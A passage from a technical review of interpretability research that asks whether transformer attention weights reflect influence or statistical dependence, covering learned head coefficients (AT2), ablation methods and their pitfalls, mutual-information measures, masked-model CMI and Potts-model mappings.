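where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. Here aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to source s, added up over the tokens of the source and averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is the coefficient of that head. Suppose that one head gives "waste" 0.6 and "film" 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The plain average ranks "film" first, at 0.40 against 0.35. With coefficients of 1 and 0.1, "waste" scores 0.61 and "film" 0.17.

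To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran 32 ablations on each. Each ablation masked a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, across all layers and heads. They recorded the probability that the model gave to its original response after each ablation, and adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and that probability (on a logit scale, which stretches values near 0 and 1). This takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but it is done only once, and AT2 then needs no ablations to score a new response.

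They used two measures of accuracy. The top-5 drop is how far the log-probability of the response falls when the five highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, over many random ablations, between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the actual probability of the response. A method can do well on the top-5 drop by finding the few most important sources, but a high LDS also requires accurate scores for the rest.

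The comparison covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and questions about documents. It also traced the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to the model's own written thoughts. AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and gradients. It performed about as well as direct ablation, which fits a separate linear model to every response and needs at least 32 extra runs each time for similar accuracy. AT2 took less than half the time of a single run, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. Its lead over plain averaging was especially large for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. Because averaging works for some models and fails for others, ablations are needed to check whether it is reliable for a new model.

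### How accurate the predictions are

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason in writing about an image. They divided each image into regions, typically between 16 and 128, cut all links to random sets of regions, and recorded how much less probable each step of the reasoning became. Like Cohen-Wang and colleagues, they learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. These are their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task:

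| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Attention, averaged over layers and heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient with respect to the pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Activation maps (TAM) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Relevance passed back through the layers (AttnLRP) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Attention with learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

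Random scores reached a correlation of 0.31 rather than zero, probably because they are all positive. Their sum falls as more regions are removed, and so does the model's probability, so any positive scores will correlate with that probability to some extent. Averaged attention, which is also always positive, did only slightly better. Learning the coefficients raised the LDS from 0.40 to 0.72 and more than tripled the top-5 drop, using no information about the image beyond the attention weights. On GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the LDS rose from 0.41 to 0.70.

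However, Kang and colleagues fitted the learned coefficients to the same kind of ablation that the test used, while the other methods in the table had no such training. The coefficients' narrow lead over AttnLRP is therefore not evidence of a better explanation, although similar accuracy at about a hundredth of the running time is still useful.

Direct ablation benefits in the same way. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested ContextCite, the direct method that AT2 tries to match, and reported LDS values of 0.83 and 0.89 on two question-answering datasets with Llama 3 8B. The models and inputs differ too much to compare these figures with those of Kang and colleagues. According to the paper, both the LDS and measures like the top-5 drop tend to favour methods based on leaving out parts of the input.

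One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments avoids this circularity because its result doesn't depend on AT2's own definition of influence. HotpotQA questions come with several passages, of which only two are relevant. They kept the passages with the highest scores, discarded the others, and let the model answer again. Its answers improved, and more so with AT2's scores than with plain averaging or with direct ablation limited to 32 runs. This evidence is indirect, since a passage can be relevant without having influenced the first answer.

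### What the learned coefficients imply

The coefficients seem to depend more on the model than on the task. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on a general set of instructions, it did about as well on news summaries and search questions as when they trained it on those tasks. The location of the useful heads varied by model. The largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly across layers in the other two models.

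The coefficient only measures how well a head's weights predict the effect of an ablation, so a large coefficient doesn't show that the head carries the information. If two heads have identical attention patterns but the second has value vectors of length zero, the second adds nothing to the output. Its weights still predict the effects of ablations exactly as well as the first head's, and training could give the large coefficient to either.

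Finding out which heads matter requires ablating heads rather than inputs. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) learned a coefficient for each head that reflects the effect of ablating it, then started with all heads ablated and restored them in order of importance. This order recovered the model's behaviour with fewer heads than orders based on attention to the image or on ablating one head at a time. Ablating one head at a time probably did worse because heads can substitute for each other.

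Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention is an imperfect proxy even with a good coefficient for each head. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to words that support either, and the weights do not separate the words that support its output from those that support the alternative. A single coefficient per head also can't represent a head that makes the response more likely when it attends to one word and less likely when it attends to another.

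AT2 also leaves out interactions between sources. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer to a question. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the log-probability of the answer by 2. The best linear fit to the four possible cases gives each sentence a score of 1. These scores fairly summarize the sentences' joint importance, but they wrongly predict a loss when only one is missing. Direct ablation with a linear model makes the same mistake, so AT2 could match it perfectly and still be wrong about redundant sentences.

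### Replacing attention with a constant pattern

If attention weights matter because they adapt to the text, a model should perform worse when its weights are fixed. In 2022, Hassid and colleagues tested this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* by replacing attention matrices in several pretrained transformers with constant ones, each the average of a head's weights over many inputs. Replacing every matrix lowered performance on six tasks by only 8% on average, and replacing half of them lowered it little or not at all. Performance dropped most in the models that had performed best before the replacement.

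This is a serious problem for using heat maps to explain single predictions. The models kept most of their performance with weights that were the same for every text, and such weights cannot explain why a model labels one review negative and another positive. The models could still have used the other words in a sentence, because even a head that always takes half of its input from the previous position moves information that depends on the text.

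A more recent experiment suggests that constant patterns can do more damage on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from left to right. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule at its third symbol. No string of this type appeared in training, so we can tell which rule a model learned from how it classified such strings afterwards.

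Before looking at those strings, Li and colleagues used familiar data to search for heads whose attention from the end of the string separated positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't. Models with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. Depth could have explained this correlation, because one-layer models had no such heads and never learned nesting, but the correlation also held within the two-layer models and within the three-layer models.

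Next, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention equally over all the symbols available to it. Some heads had always attended more to the positions that break the rule. In models with these heads, accuracy on the new strings fell, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply the rule. Other heads, which the paper calls sign-matching, had switched between the two sets of positions depending on the last symbol of the string. In models with these heads, which were much more common, accuracy rose, so the attention pattern that had predicted nesting was interfering with it. Ablating heads one at a time, or replacing their attention with its average, gave the same pattern of results.

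Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of these heads did behave differently on unfamiliar strings. In another 79 models, which turned English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating it barely changed how the models handled new sentences. An attention pattern can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without causing it. These predictions required comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task, and nobody has that many versions of a large language model.

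The same experiment weakens the argument from constant patterns. On strings like those in training, equal attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested the models only on familiar strings would have concluded that their attention patterns hardly mattered.

### Cutting single links and comparing with controls

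Knocking out single links can show whether a head that attends to a token also uses information from that token. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) studies how models connect a cultural item with a group of people. A typical question asks which of two equally experienced presenters, one Chinese and one Caucasian American, a festival should choose for a talk on Feng Shui, or whether either would do. The benchmark counts the Chinese presenter as correct, and Floro and Benedetto take no position on whether it should.

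They wrote 847 pairs of questions that differed in a single identity, which was the group associated with the item in one question and an unrelated group in the other. The binding strength is how much the associated group shifts the log-odds away from "either could be chosen" and towards picking a person. They then selected two or three heads per model whose attention from the identities to the item best distinguished the two versions. So far, the evidence for these heads was only correlational.

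In those heads alone, they cut the links from the associated identity to the item. As a control, they cut the links from the other identity in the question to the same item. The models came in a version trained to follow instructions and a base version without that training:

| Model | Binding strength, instruction-trained | Change after cutting the associated identity's links | Change after cutting the other identity's links | Binding strength, base | Change in base version, associated identity's links |
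|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.45 | −23.5% | +5.8% | 0.044 | −9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.95 | −13.2% | +5.6% | 0.192 | −13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | −16.4% | +5.9% | 0.049 | −14.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.91 | −12.3% | +5.3% | 0.103 | −17.4% |

The control interferes with the same heads and the same item, so if disturbing the heads in general had caused the damage, cutting the other identity's links should also have weakened the binding. Instead, the binding became slightly stronger. Floro and Benedetto also cut the associated identity's links in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times for each instruction-trained model. None of the 400 trials matched the effect of the selected heads. This second control is weaker than it looks, because many random heads probably had little attention weight on the item, and by the formula above, cutting a link with almost no weight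 changes almost nothing. Random heads with weights on the link as large as those of the selected heads would have been a better comparison.

The links found using attention weights do have some influence in the model here. But at least three quarters of the binding remained after the knockout in every model, so most of it goes through other paths. The results for the base models are also less impressive than the percentages suggest. A binding strength of 3.45 multiplies the odds of picking a person by about 31, while a strength of 0.044 raises them by about 4%, and the knockout removed less than a tenth of that.

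Scaling the links' contribution instead of cutting it adds some support. In the instruction-trained versions of Mistral, Gemma and Nemo, the binding grew steadily as Floro and Benedetto increased the contribution from zero to three times its normal size. In Llama, the binding dropped at the highest setting.

A model can also contain information that does not control its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, which tested how models use answers from outside. In one of their examples, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, although the correct result is 127. Models that correctly rejected a false answer when asked to check it often adopted it anyway, in 93 to 100% of cases on one type of logic problem. Using knockouts and related interventions, they found that the outside answer enters the model's own at about four fifths of the depth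 of both Llama and Qwen. In Llama, they could read the result of the model's check from its internal vectors, but changing the vectors along the direction they read it from barely changed the decision. In Gemma, a corresponding change altered the decision. These experiments examined internal vectors rather than attention weights, but people make the same inference from heat maps when they assume that a model uses the information they can read from it, and that inference held in Gemma but not in Llama.

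### When zeroing a head supports a causal claim

Researchers judge attention weights against ablations, but ablations can also go wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a basic error in an existing program that was supposed to zero single heads among the 144 in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed a slice of the layer's output after a matrix had mixed the heads' outputs, so each number it zeroed contained contributions from every head in the layer.

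Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). The correct method zeroes the first head's output before the mixing, which gives (1, −1). The faulty method zeroes the first number after the mixing, which gives (0, 2), a result that doesn't correspond to removing either head. On a task where GPT-2 had to continue a repeated list of words, the two methods gave effects with a correlation of 0.057 across heads, and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001.

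The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the lists right and none of the sums in a simple arithmetic test. Ablation could not lower its accuracy on the sums, and on the lists, removing an important head could leave the top-ranked word unchanged. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct continuation. Zeroing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, a drop of about a third in the correct word's probability.

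Zeroing any head does some damage, so the effect of 0.41 has to be compared with the effect of zeroing other heads. Huang chose the five heads using half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half, so that the selection would not inflate the result. Random sets of five heads had an average effect of 0.03, or 0.05 when drawn from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 draws of each kind reached 0.41. The five heads therefore influence how GPT-2 continues the lists.

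It is less clear whether these heads are specialised for this task. Zeroing them also hurt the arithmetic, and the difference between the two effects was only 0.14, not clearly more than for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger repetition that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.06 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads were clearly more important for the lists. These results come from two closely related small models and one artificial task, but the same mistakes are easy to make in larger models.

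A head's output is almost never exactly zero in normal use, so part of the measured effect of zeroing it may come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input rather than from losing the head's information. Replacing the output with its average avoids the most extreme cases, though Huang did not try this. Zeroing a head also changes what later heads attend to. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* prevents this by keeping all attention patterns at their original values during the ablation. This isolates what the head adds through its output but leaves out any influence it has on where later heads attend.

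An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the head may be irrelevant or another part of the network may have compensated for its loss on the examples tested. Li and colleagues found that removing the attention patterns from their parenthesis models had little effect on familiar strings but a large effect on new ones. They suspect that the models contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere.

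## What mutual information computed from attention weights measures

Besides running ablations, researchers have calculated mutual information from attention. But mutual information relates two random variables, and an attention matrix is a fixed table of numbers for one input. Anyone who applies the formula has to decide what varies, and researchers have made very different choices:

| Quantity | First variable | Second variable |
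|---|---|---|
| Information between positions | A position picked at random | The position it attends to |
| Agreement between two runs | An attention weight in one run | The same weight in another run |
| Information in attended vectors | The vector with a given attention rank | The model's output |
| CMI from predictions | The word at one position | The word at another position, given the context |

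Only the conditional mutual information (CMI) computed from the model's predictions measures dependence between tokens, because only it treats the words themselves as uncertain. It is calculated from the model's output probabilities, not its attention weights.

### Information between positions

Each row of an attention matrix sums to 1 and so has the form of a probability distribution. Suppose we pick one of the N positions at random, call it q, and then pick a position k with probability A(q,k). The mutual information between the two picks is

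I(Q;K) = (1/N) Σ A(q,k) log( A(q,k) / Ā(k) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of positions and Ā(k) is the average of column k. The result tells us how much knowing the attending position helps us to guess the position it attends to.

If every position attends only to itself, A is the identity matrix and every column averages 1/N. Each of the N diagonal entries then contributes (1/N) log N, so the total is log N, the largest possible value. If all rows are identical, every entry equals its column average, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

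The mutual information computed from attention weights, I(Q;K), has little to do with dependence between tokens. For example, if every position in the four-word review "What a total waste" attends only to "waste", the head copies that word's value vector to every position. The model's prediction may depend on nothing else, yet I(Q;K) is 0. If every position attends only to itself instead, I(Q;K) is 2 bits, although the head moves no information between words.

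In a decoder, the rule that positions cannot attend to later ones also creates mutual information. In the earlier three-token example, the head that spreads its attention evenly over the allowed positions has an I(Q;K) of 0.44 bits out of a possible 1.58, all of which comes from the triangular shape of the attention matrix.

The measure is more useful for describing the shape of an attention pattern. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *UNIP*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a version scaled between 0 and 1 to distinguish three patterns. In local attention, patches attend to their neighbours and the value is high. In global attention, they all attend to the same foreground objects and the value is close to zero. Hybrid attention combines the two, and its value falls in between.

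Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors of one layer at a time to find out which attention pattern helps to label the pixels of infrared images. In models trained with labels or by comparing images, accuracy usually peaked near layers with hybrid attention, about three quarters of the way through, so more mutual information was not better. They also used mutual information to choose which layer of a large model a smaller one should learn to imitate. The smaller models improved considerably, but their training images and the layers that produced the final labels had also changed, so the improvement doesn't show how much the measure helped.

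In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) averaged I(Q;K) over images and heads and called the result conditional mutual information. The name is correct because they condition on the image and the head. But they do not condition on the contents of the other patches, so the result does not show whether two patches still carry information about each other once the rest of the image is known.

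Yu and colleagues found that the mutual information dropped sharply in the deeper layers of models trained to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. It stayed higher in models trained to fill in hidden patches. Across models and layers, it correlated at 0.70 with how strongly the query and key vectors depended on a patch's absolute position in the image. They conclude that positional information in the queries and keys causes local attention, since the model computes attention from these vectors. That is plausible, but they did not remove the positional information to check whether local attention disappeared.

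The formula also does not depend on which patches are neighbours. If every patch attended only to its mirror image on the opposite side of the picture, I(Q;K) would again be log N. A high value indicates local attention only if the attention maps show patches attending to their surroundings, as they did in these models.

### Agreement between two runs

Klein and Nabi (2022), in *miCSE*, used mutual information to train BERT to produce sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. They ran each sentence through the network twice with different dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They then divided the attention weights into blocks by layer and head, sampled the same entries from both runs, and took logarithms. They calculated each block's mutual information from the correlation ρ between the two sets of logarithms, using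 the Gaussian formula −½ ln(1 − ρ²). This formula holds if the attention weights are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are Gaussian, and Klein and Nabi report that this model fits well. A correlation of 0.9 gives a mutual information of 0.83 nats, and a correlation of 0.99 gives 1.96 nats.

Each observation is a pair of positions, and the two variables are that pair's attention weight with and without a particular disturbance. High mutual information means that the attention pattern is repeatable. An attention sink that receives a large weight in both runs raises ρ, however little it contributes to the output. The partial correlations that Rohekar and colleagues derive from AAᵀ instead relate the output vectors of different tokens.

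Klein and Nabi added the number to the training objective with a small coefficient, so that the network learned to keep its attention stable. They did not use the number to explain predictions. The resulting embeddings were about as good as those of competing methods when trained on all the data, and better when trained on only a small part. Klein and Nabi suspect that the method works because attention maps are related to syntax, but stable attention could help for other reasons.

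### Information in attended vectors

A third approach tests whether the vectors that receive the most attention contain the most information about the model's output. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ran this test in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, using the same tasks and datasets as Jain and Wallace. For each text, they ranked the vectors entering the attention layer by attention weight. They put the top-ranked vectors from all texts into one group, the second-ranked vectors into another, and so on.

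To estimate mutual information, they grouped similar vectors into 50 to 200 clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster's number. They also divided the outputs into five clusters for two-class tasks, and used the predicted class for other tasks. They could then count how often each vector cluster occurred with each output. As a simplified example, suppose there are two equally common vector clusters. If 90% of the texts in one receive a negative label and 90% of those in the other receive a positive label, the mutual information between the vectors and the output is 0.53 bits. It is zero if the texts in each cluster are split evenly between the labels.

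Finally, they compared the order of the ranks by attention with their order by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that penalises errors near the top more heavily. The average τ depended on how the model computed its attention scores:

| Attention mechanism | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Additive (a small network with one hidden layer scores each vector) | 0.80 |
| Deep (a network with several layers scores each vector) | 0.74 |
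| Scaled dot product | 0.45 |

An LSTM with additive attention did best, at 0.92. The low score for dot-product attention is weak evidence about transformers, which use scaled dot products, because the classification tasks had no query to compare the vectors with. On those tasks, the "dot product" was only a linear score for each vector.

Wen and colleagues next kept the LSTM's vectors fixed and trained a new attention layer. On all 11 datasets τ stayed the same or rose slightly, so the attention layer can learn to find informative vectors. When they fixed the attention scores and trained everything else, τ fell by 0.07 to 1.70 on every dataset.

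These results favour attention, but part of the agreement may be automatic. The model computes its output from the weighted average of the vectors, so a vector with a large weight tends to share information with the output simply because of that weight. Suppose three vectors are independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output is the sign of their weighted average. Because of its weight, the first coin always decides the output and shares 1 bit with it, while the others share nothing. The test also uses the model's output instead of the correct label. For both reasons, it is closer to a test of influence in the model than of dependence in the data.

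Two almost entirely different heat maps of the same articles can also both pass the test. Wen and colleagues trained adversarial models with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method and found that τ fell by at most 0.09, which they count as evidence that attention is robust. But on AG News, τ fell by only 0.05 even though the adversary's attention hardly overlapped with the original model's (a JSD of 0.664 out of a possible 0.69). An LSTM copies information between neighbouring positions, so several vectors in a text may be equally informative.

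Each estimate pools one attention rank across all texts, so it does not show that the top word in a single text's heat map was the most informative. The ranking also became unreliable when the weights were close together. A modified softmax that tends to produce more unequal weights raised τ, or left it unchanged, in 85 of 99 models. Wen and colleagues studied the vectors entering the attention layer, and they acknowledge that linking these to the input words needs further work.

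### CMI as a reason for a new kind of attention

Cukier (2026), in *Enhancing Attention with Higher-Order Attention*, starts from conditional mutual information but does not estimate it. The starting point is the chain rule

I(X₁, …, X_{T−1}; X_T) = Σₜ I(Xₜ; X_T | X₁, …, X_{t−1})

The information that all earlier tokens provide about token T is a sum with one term per token, and each term counts only what the tokens before it had not already provided. Cukier replaces the long history in each term with one earlier token at a time. This suggests attention weights that depend on two queries instead of one:

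p(k_s | q_t, q_T) = softmax( x_sᵀ W (x_t + x_T) )

Here x_s, x_t and x_T are the vectors of three tokens, W is a learned matrix, and the softmax runs over the positions s. The paper uses CMI as a design principle. It does not calculate CMI from a trained model or report any experiments, so it provides no evidence about what attention weights measure.

The formula also captures less than the chain rule suggests. The exponential in the softmax turns the sum x_t + x_T into a product, so the new weights are the product of the two queries' ordinary weights for each token, rescaled to sum to 1. If one query gives two tokens the weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the pair gives them 0.5 each. The score cannot identify a token that matters only for a particular combination of the two queries, as in the xor of two coins.

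### CMI from the model's predictions

A masked language model such as BERT predicts hidden words, and its predictions define a CMI between any two of them. Let Xᵢ and Xⱼ be the words at two masked positions and let c be the visible context. Then

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | C = c) = Σ p(xⱼ | c) · KL( p(Xᵢ | xⱼ, c) ‖ p(Xᵢ | c) )

where the sum runs over the possible words xⱼ. In other words, fill in one blank, measure how far the prediction for the other blank moves, and average over the ways to fill in the first. This is the CMI in one particular context, and averaging it over contexts gives the CMI defined at the beginning of the report.

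Suppose a model completing "The capital of ___ is ___" considers only France and Italy, with equal probability. Before either blank is filled, it gives Paris and Rome a probability of ½ each. Once we fill in France, Paris has probability 1, and the KL divergence is 1 · log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit. Italy also gives 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. If the context made France 90% likely, France would contribute 0.9 · 0.15 bits and Italy 0.1 · 3.32 bits, for a CMI of 0.47 bits. The CMI would be lower because there would be less uncertainty to remove, even though the two words would still determine each other completely.

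This example takes three forward passes through the network, one with both blanks open and one for each country. A pass with one blank filled gives new predictions for all the other blanks, so covering every pair takes 1 + mk passes for m blanks with k candidate words each. For 100 blanks and 10 candidates, that is 1,001 passes. Using a whole vocabulary of 50,000 words would take about five million. The first pass also produces an attention matrix without further passes, which explains its appeal as a substitute in masked diffusion language models, where decoding requires choosing which blanks can safely be filled at the same time.

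### Precedents in masked language models

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used a simpler score for the words that actually occur in a sentence:

log( p(wᵢ | all other words) / p(wᵢ | all other words except wⱼ) )

This pointwise score is for one pair of words, not an average over possible words. If France has a 90% probability, the score would be 0.15 bits for a sentence about France and Paris and 3.32 bits for one about Italy and Rome, whereas the CMI is 0.47 bits for both. Scoring every pair in a 20-word sentence takes 20 passes with one word masked and 190 with two.

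In theory the score is the same in both directions, but the training of these models doesn't guarantee this. BERT's prediction of the city from the country may be inconsistent with its prediction of the country from the city. Hoover and colleagues added the two scores and found that this made little difference to their results.

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, estimated the full CMI between two words, given all the other words in the sentence. They proved that the estimate's error is at most the average KL divergence between the true distribution of the masked word and the model's prediction. Training a masked language model reduces this divergence, so better models should give better estimates. But nobody knows the true distribution of words in natural text, so we can't use the bound to work out how large BERT's error is. The bound also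 assumes that the words used to fill in the blank come from the true distribution. In their experiments, they had to draw these words from BERT, by masking both words and repeatedly resampling each one given the other.

Zhang and Hashimoto also addressed hidden confounders, such as a topic that many words share. They proved that a hidden confounder can inflate the CMI by at most twice its remaining entropy once the other words are known. This bound may be small in a nearly complete sentence. But when most of a text is masked, the topic can remain uncertain, and much of the CMI between two blanks may come from it.

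Both groups tested how well their scores recover syntax. They linked the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total score and counted how many links matched those drawn by linguists. On sentences of up to 10 words, Zhang and Hashimoto matched 58.7% of links with CMI, 52.4% with a pointwise conditional score and 33.9% with pointwise mutual information that ignores the context. Linking each word to the next matched 54.1%. Hoover and colleagues tested several models on sentences of all lengths and matched at most about half of the links, roughly the same as linking each word to the next, so they were less optimistic about recovering syntax from such scores.

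Syntax is a poor guide to statistical dependence, though. In one sentence, CMI linked "or" to "either", which counted as an error although the two words clearly predict each other. Disagreement between models is a more worrying problem for measuring dependence in the data. In the study by Hoover and colleagues, trees from different models shared only 25 to 48% of their links. BERT favoured adjacent words much more than XLNet, which learns to predict words in random orders. A tree keeps only the strongest links, so small differences in the scores can change many of them. Even so, the CMI from a model's predictions describes the distribution the model has learned, and two models can learn noticeably different ones.

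### A network trained to test for conditional independence

A transformer can also learn to perform conditional independence tests. Duong, Hoang and Nguyen (2025), in *Amortized Conditional Independence Testing*, trained one called ACID on artificial datasets for which they knew the right answer. It takes a table of observations of X, Y and Z and outputs a score for whether X and Y are dependent given Z. To obtain a p-value, they compared this score with the scores of training datasets in which X and Y were conditionally independent. ACID uses attention to move information between the rows and columns of the table, but Duong and colleagues don't interpret the weights. They take their evidence about independence from the network's output, which they can check against known answers.

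Duong and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that ACID gives a dependent dataset a higher score than an independent one, so guessing would score 50%. With only five observations per dataset, ACID scored more than 80%, while three established tests stayed near 50%. With 100 or more observations, it scored almost 100%. On real measurements of proteins in cells, ACID scored 78% after brief further training, compared with 74% for the best of the other tests. Its results depend on how closely the data resemble the artificial training sets. When trained and tested on the most strongly nonlinear data, it falsely detected dependence in about 20% of the independent datasets.

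ACID requires many observations of the same three variables, and a single text provides only one observation. Applying it to two blanks in a sentence would mean sampling many completions from a language model and converting the words to numbers. The result would again describe the model's distribution, and the sampling would also take many forward passes.

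## When training makes attention match the dependence in the data

In a few simplified settings, training provably makes the attention weights themselves match the dependence in the data. Researchers choose a distribution with a known structure, derive or observe what a small transformer learns from it, and compare the attention with that structure.

Depending on the setting, attention weights can equal the strength of a dependence, identify the token that another token depends on, or give the probability of such a link. The proofs rely on transformers or training methods much simpler than those used for language models.

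### Factored attention and the Potts model

The closest match involves the Potts model, which physicists use for interacting particles. It gives each site one of several values and makes some combinations more likely than others through couplings between pairs of sites. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, use the form

P(s) ∝ exp( β Σ Jᵢⱼ U(sᵢ, sⱼ) )

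where the sum runs over all pairs of sites. Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between sites i and j, U measures how well two values go together, and β sets the overall scale. In a text, the sites would be positions and the values would be words.

If someone hides site i, the probability that it has the value c is

p(sᵢ = c | all other sites) = exp( β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(c, sⱼ) ) / N

where N is the same exponential summed over all possible values. If Jᵢⱼ is zero, site j drops out of the formula, so i and j are conditionally independent given the rest. A coupling is therefore a direct dependence, which remains when all other sites are known.

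Suppose three sites form a chain and each takes one of two values. Let U be 1 when two sites have equal values and 0 otherwise, and let βJ be ln 9 ≈ 2.2 between neighbours and 0 between the two ends. Neighbours then agree 90% of the time and the ends agree 82% of the time, so the ends are correlated even though J between them is 0.

In ordinary attention, both the weights and the value vectors depend on words and positions together. Rende and colleagues separate the two. In their factored attention, the weights depend only on positions and the value vectors only on words. The score for value c at a hidden site i is then

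Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V(c, sⱼ)

and a softmax over c turns the scores into probabilities. This is the Potts formula with A in place of βJ and V in place of U, so an attention weight is a coupling strength. Softmax weights are never negative, however, so a single head can match only couplings that all have the same sign.

Fitting a Potts model directly takes a lot of computation, because normalising P(s) requires a sum over every possible sequence, about 10²⁶ for 20 sites with 20 values each. The pseudo-likelihood method avoids this sum by maximising the probability of each site given the others. Masked language modelling also maximises the probability of each hidden token given the others, and with factored attention the two objectives are identical. If the data come from such a Potts model, the learned couplings therefore converge to the true ones as the number of training sequences grows.

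This guarantee doesn't help when there is little training data. In a simplified version with Gaussian variables, the test error rose as training sequences were added, until there were as many sequences as sites, and then fell.

Rende and colleagues tested the match between attention and dependence on 3,000 sequences of 20 sites, each taking one of 20 values, in which every coupling was 0 or 1. One layer of factored attention reached the lowest possible test loss and recovered the couplings perfectly. One layer of a standard transformer did neither, although its attention map partly resembled the coupling matrix J. A three-layer standard transformer predicted better than the one-layer version but was harder to interpret, because there is no straightforward way to combine its attention maps into one.

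Factored attention differs greatly from a language model because its weights are the same for every input, while the dependences between words change from sentence to sentence. Potts couplings also link only pairs of sites, so they can't represent the dependence among two coins and their xor, which involves all three variables at once. Rende and colleagues expect such interactions to require more layers. Even a perfect map of J would not be a causal graph, because J also links variables that cause the same effect (a collider).

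### Protein contacts

The best-known practical use of these couplings is predicting which amino acids touch in a folded protein. Amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up touching when the protein folds. A mutation at one of two touching sites can make a matching mutation at the other more likely to survive, so the two sites are statistically dependent across related proteins. If site A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also be correlated, even if they don't touch. Predicting contacts therefore requires couplings rather than correlations. Researchers were fitting Potts models for this purpose, some by pseudo-likelihood, before transformers existed.

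In 2020, Bhattacharya and colleagues applied factored attention to protein sequences. Rende and colleagues report that a single layer did as well as a deep transformer and significantly better than a single layer of ordinary attention, but that the 2020 paper did not explicitly explain why. The Potts equivalence could explain this, because one layer of factored attention has the same form as the Potts model, which had already worked for predicting contacts.

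It also suggests why the success may not carry over to text. In a family of aligned protein sequences, a given site plays much the same role in every sequence, so one fixed map can work for all of them. In text, the seventeenth word may be a verb in one sentence and a preposition in another, so a fixed map is less likely to work.

One can also read couplings from a model's output by changing the value at one site and measuring how the prediction at another site changes. Suppose the first site in the three-site chain is hidden. Flipping the second site changes the log-odds of the first from 2.2 to −2.2. Flipping the third while the second stays fixed does not change those log-odds, which correctly indicates that the first and third sites are not coupled.

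This works for any network that has learned the right conditional probabilities, including one with several layers whose attention maps no longer resemble J. Like the estimates of CMI from a masked language model, it measures dependence through predictions and needs extra passes through the network. The couplings are a property of the learned distribution, and attention maps show them directly only in a suitable architecture, so the success of attention on protein contacts is weaker support for reading attention maps than it appears.

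### How gradient descent finds a single parent

The Potts result describes the best solution, while *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, by Nichani, Damian and Lee, analyzes the training process. The paper's training sequences all share a fixed graph in which each position has at most one parent, always an earlier position. The transformer is not given this graph. Each sequence has a new transition rule π, which gives the probability of each token value given the parent's value. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it under π.

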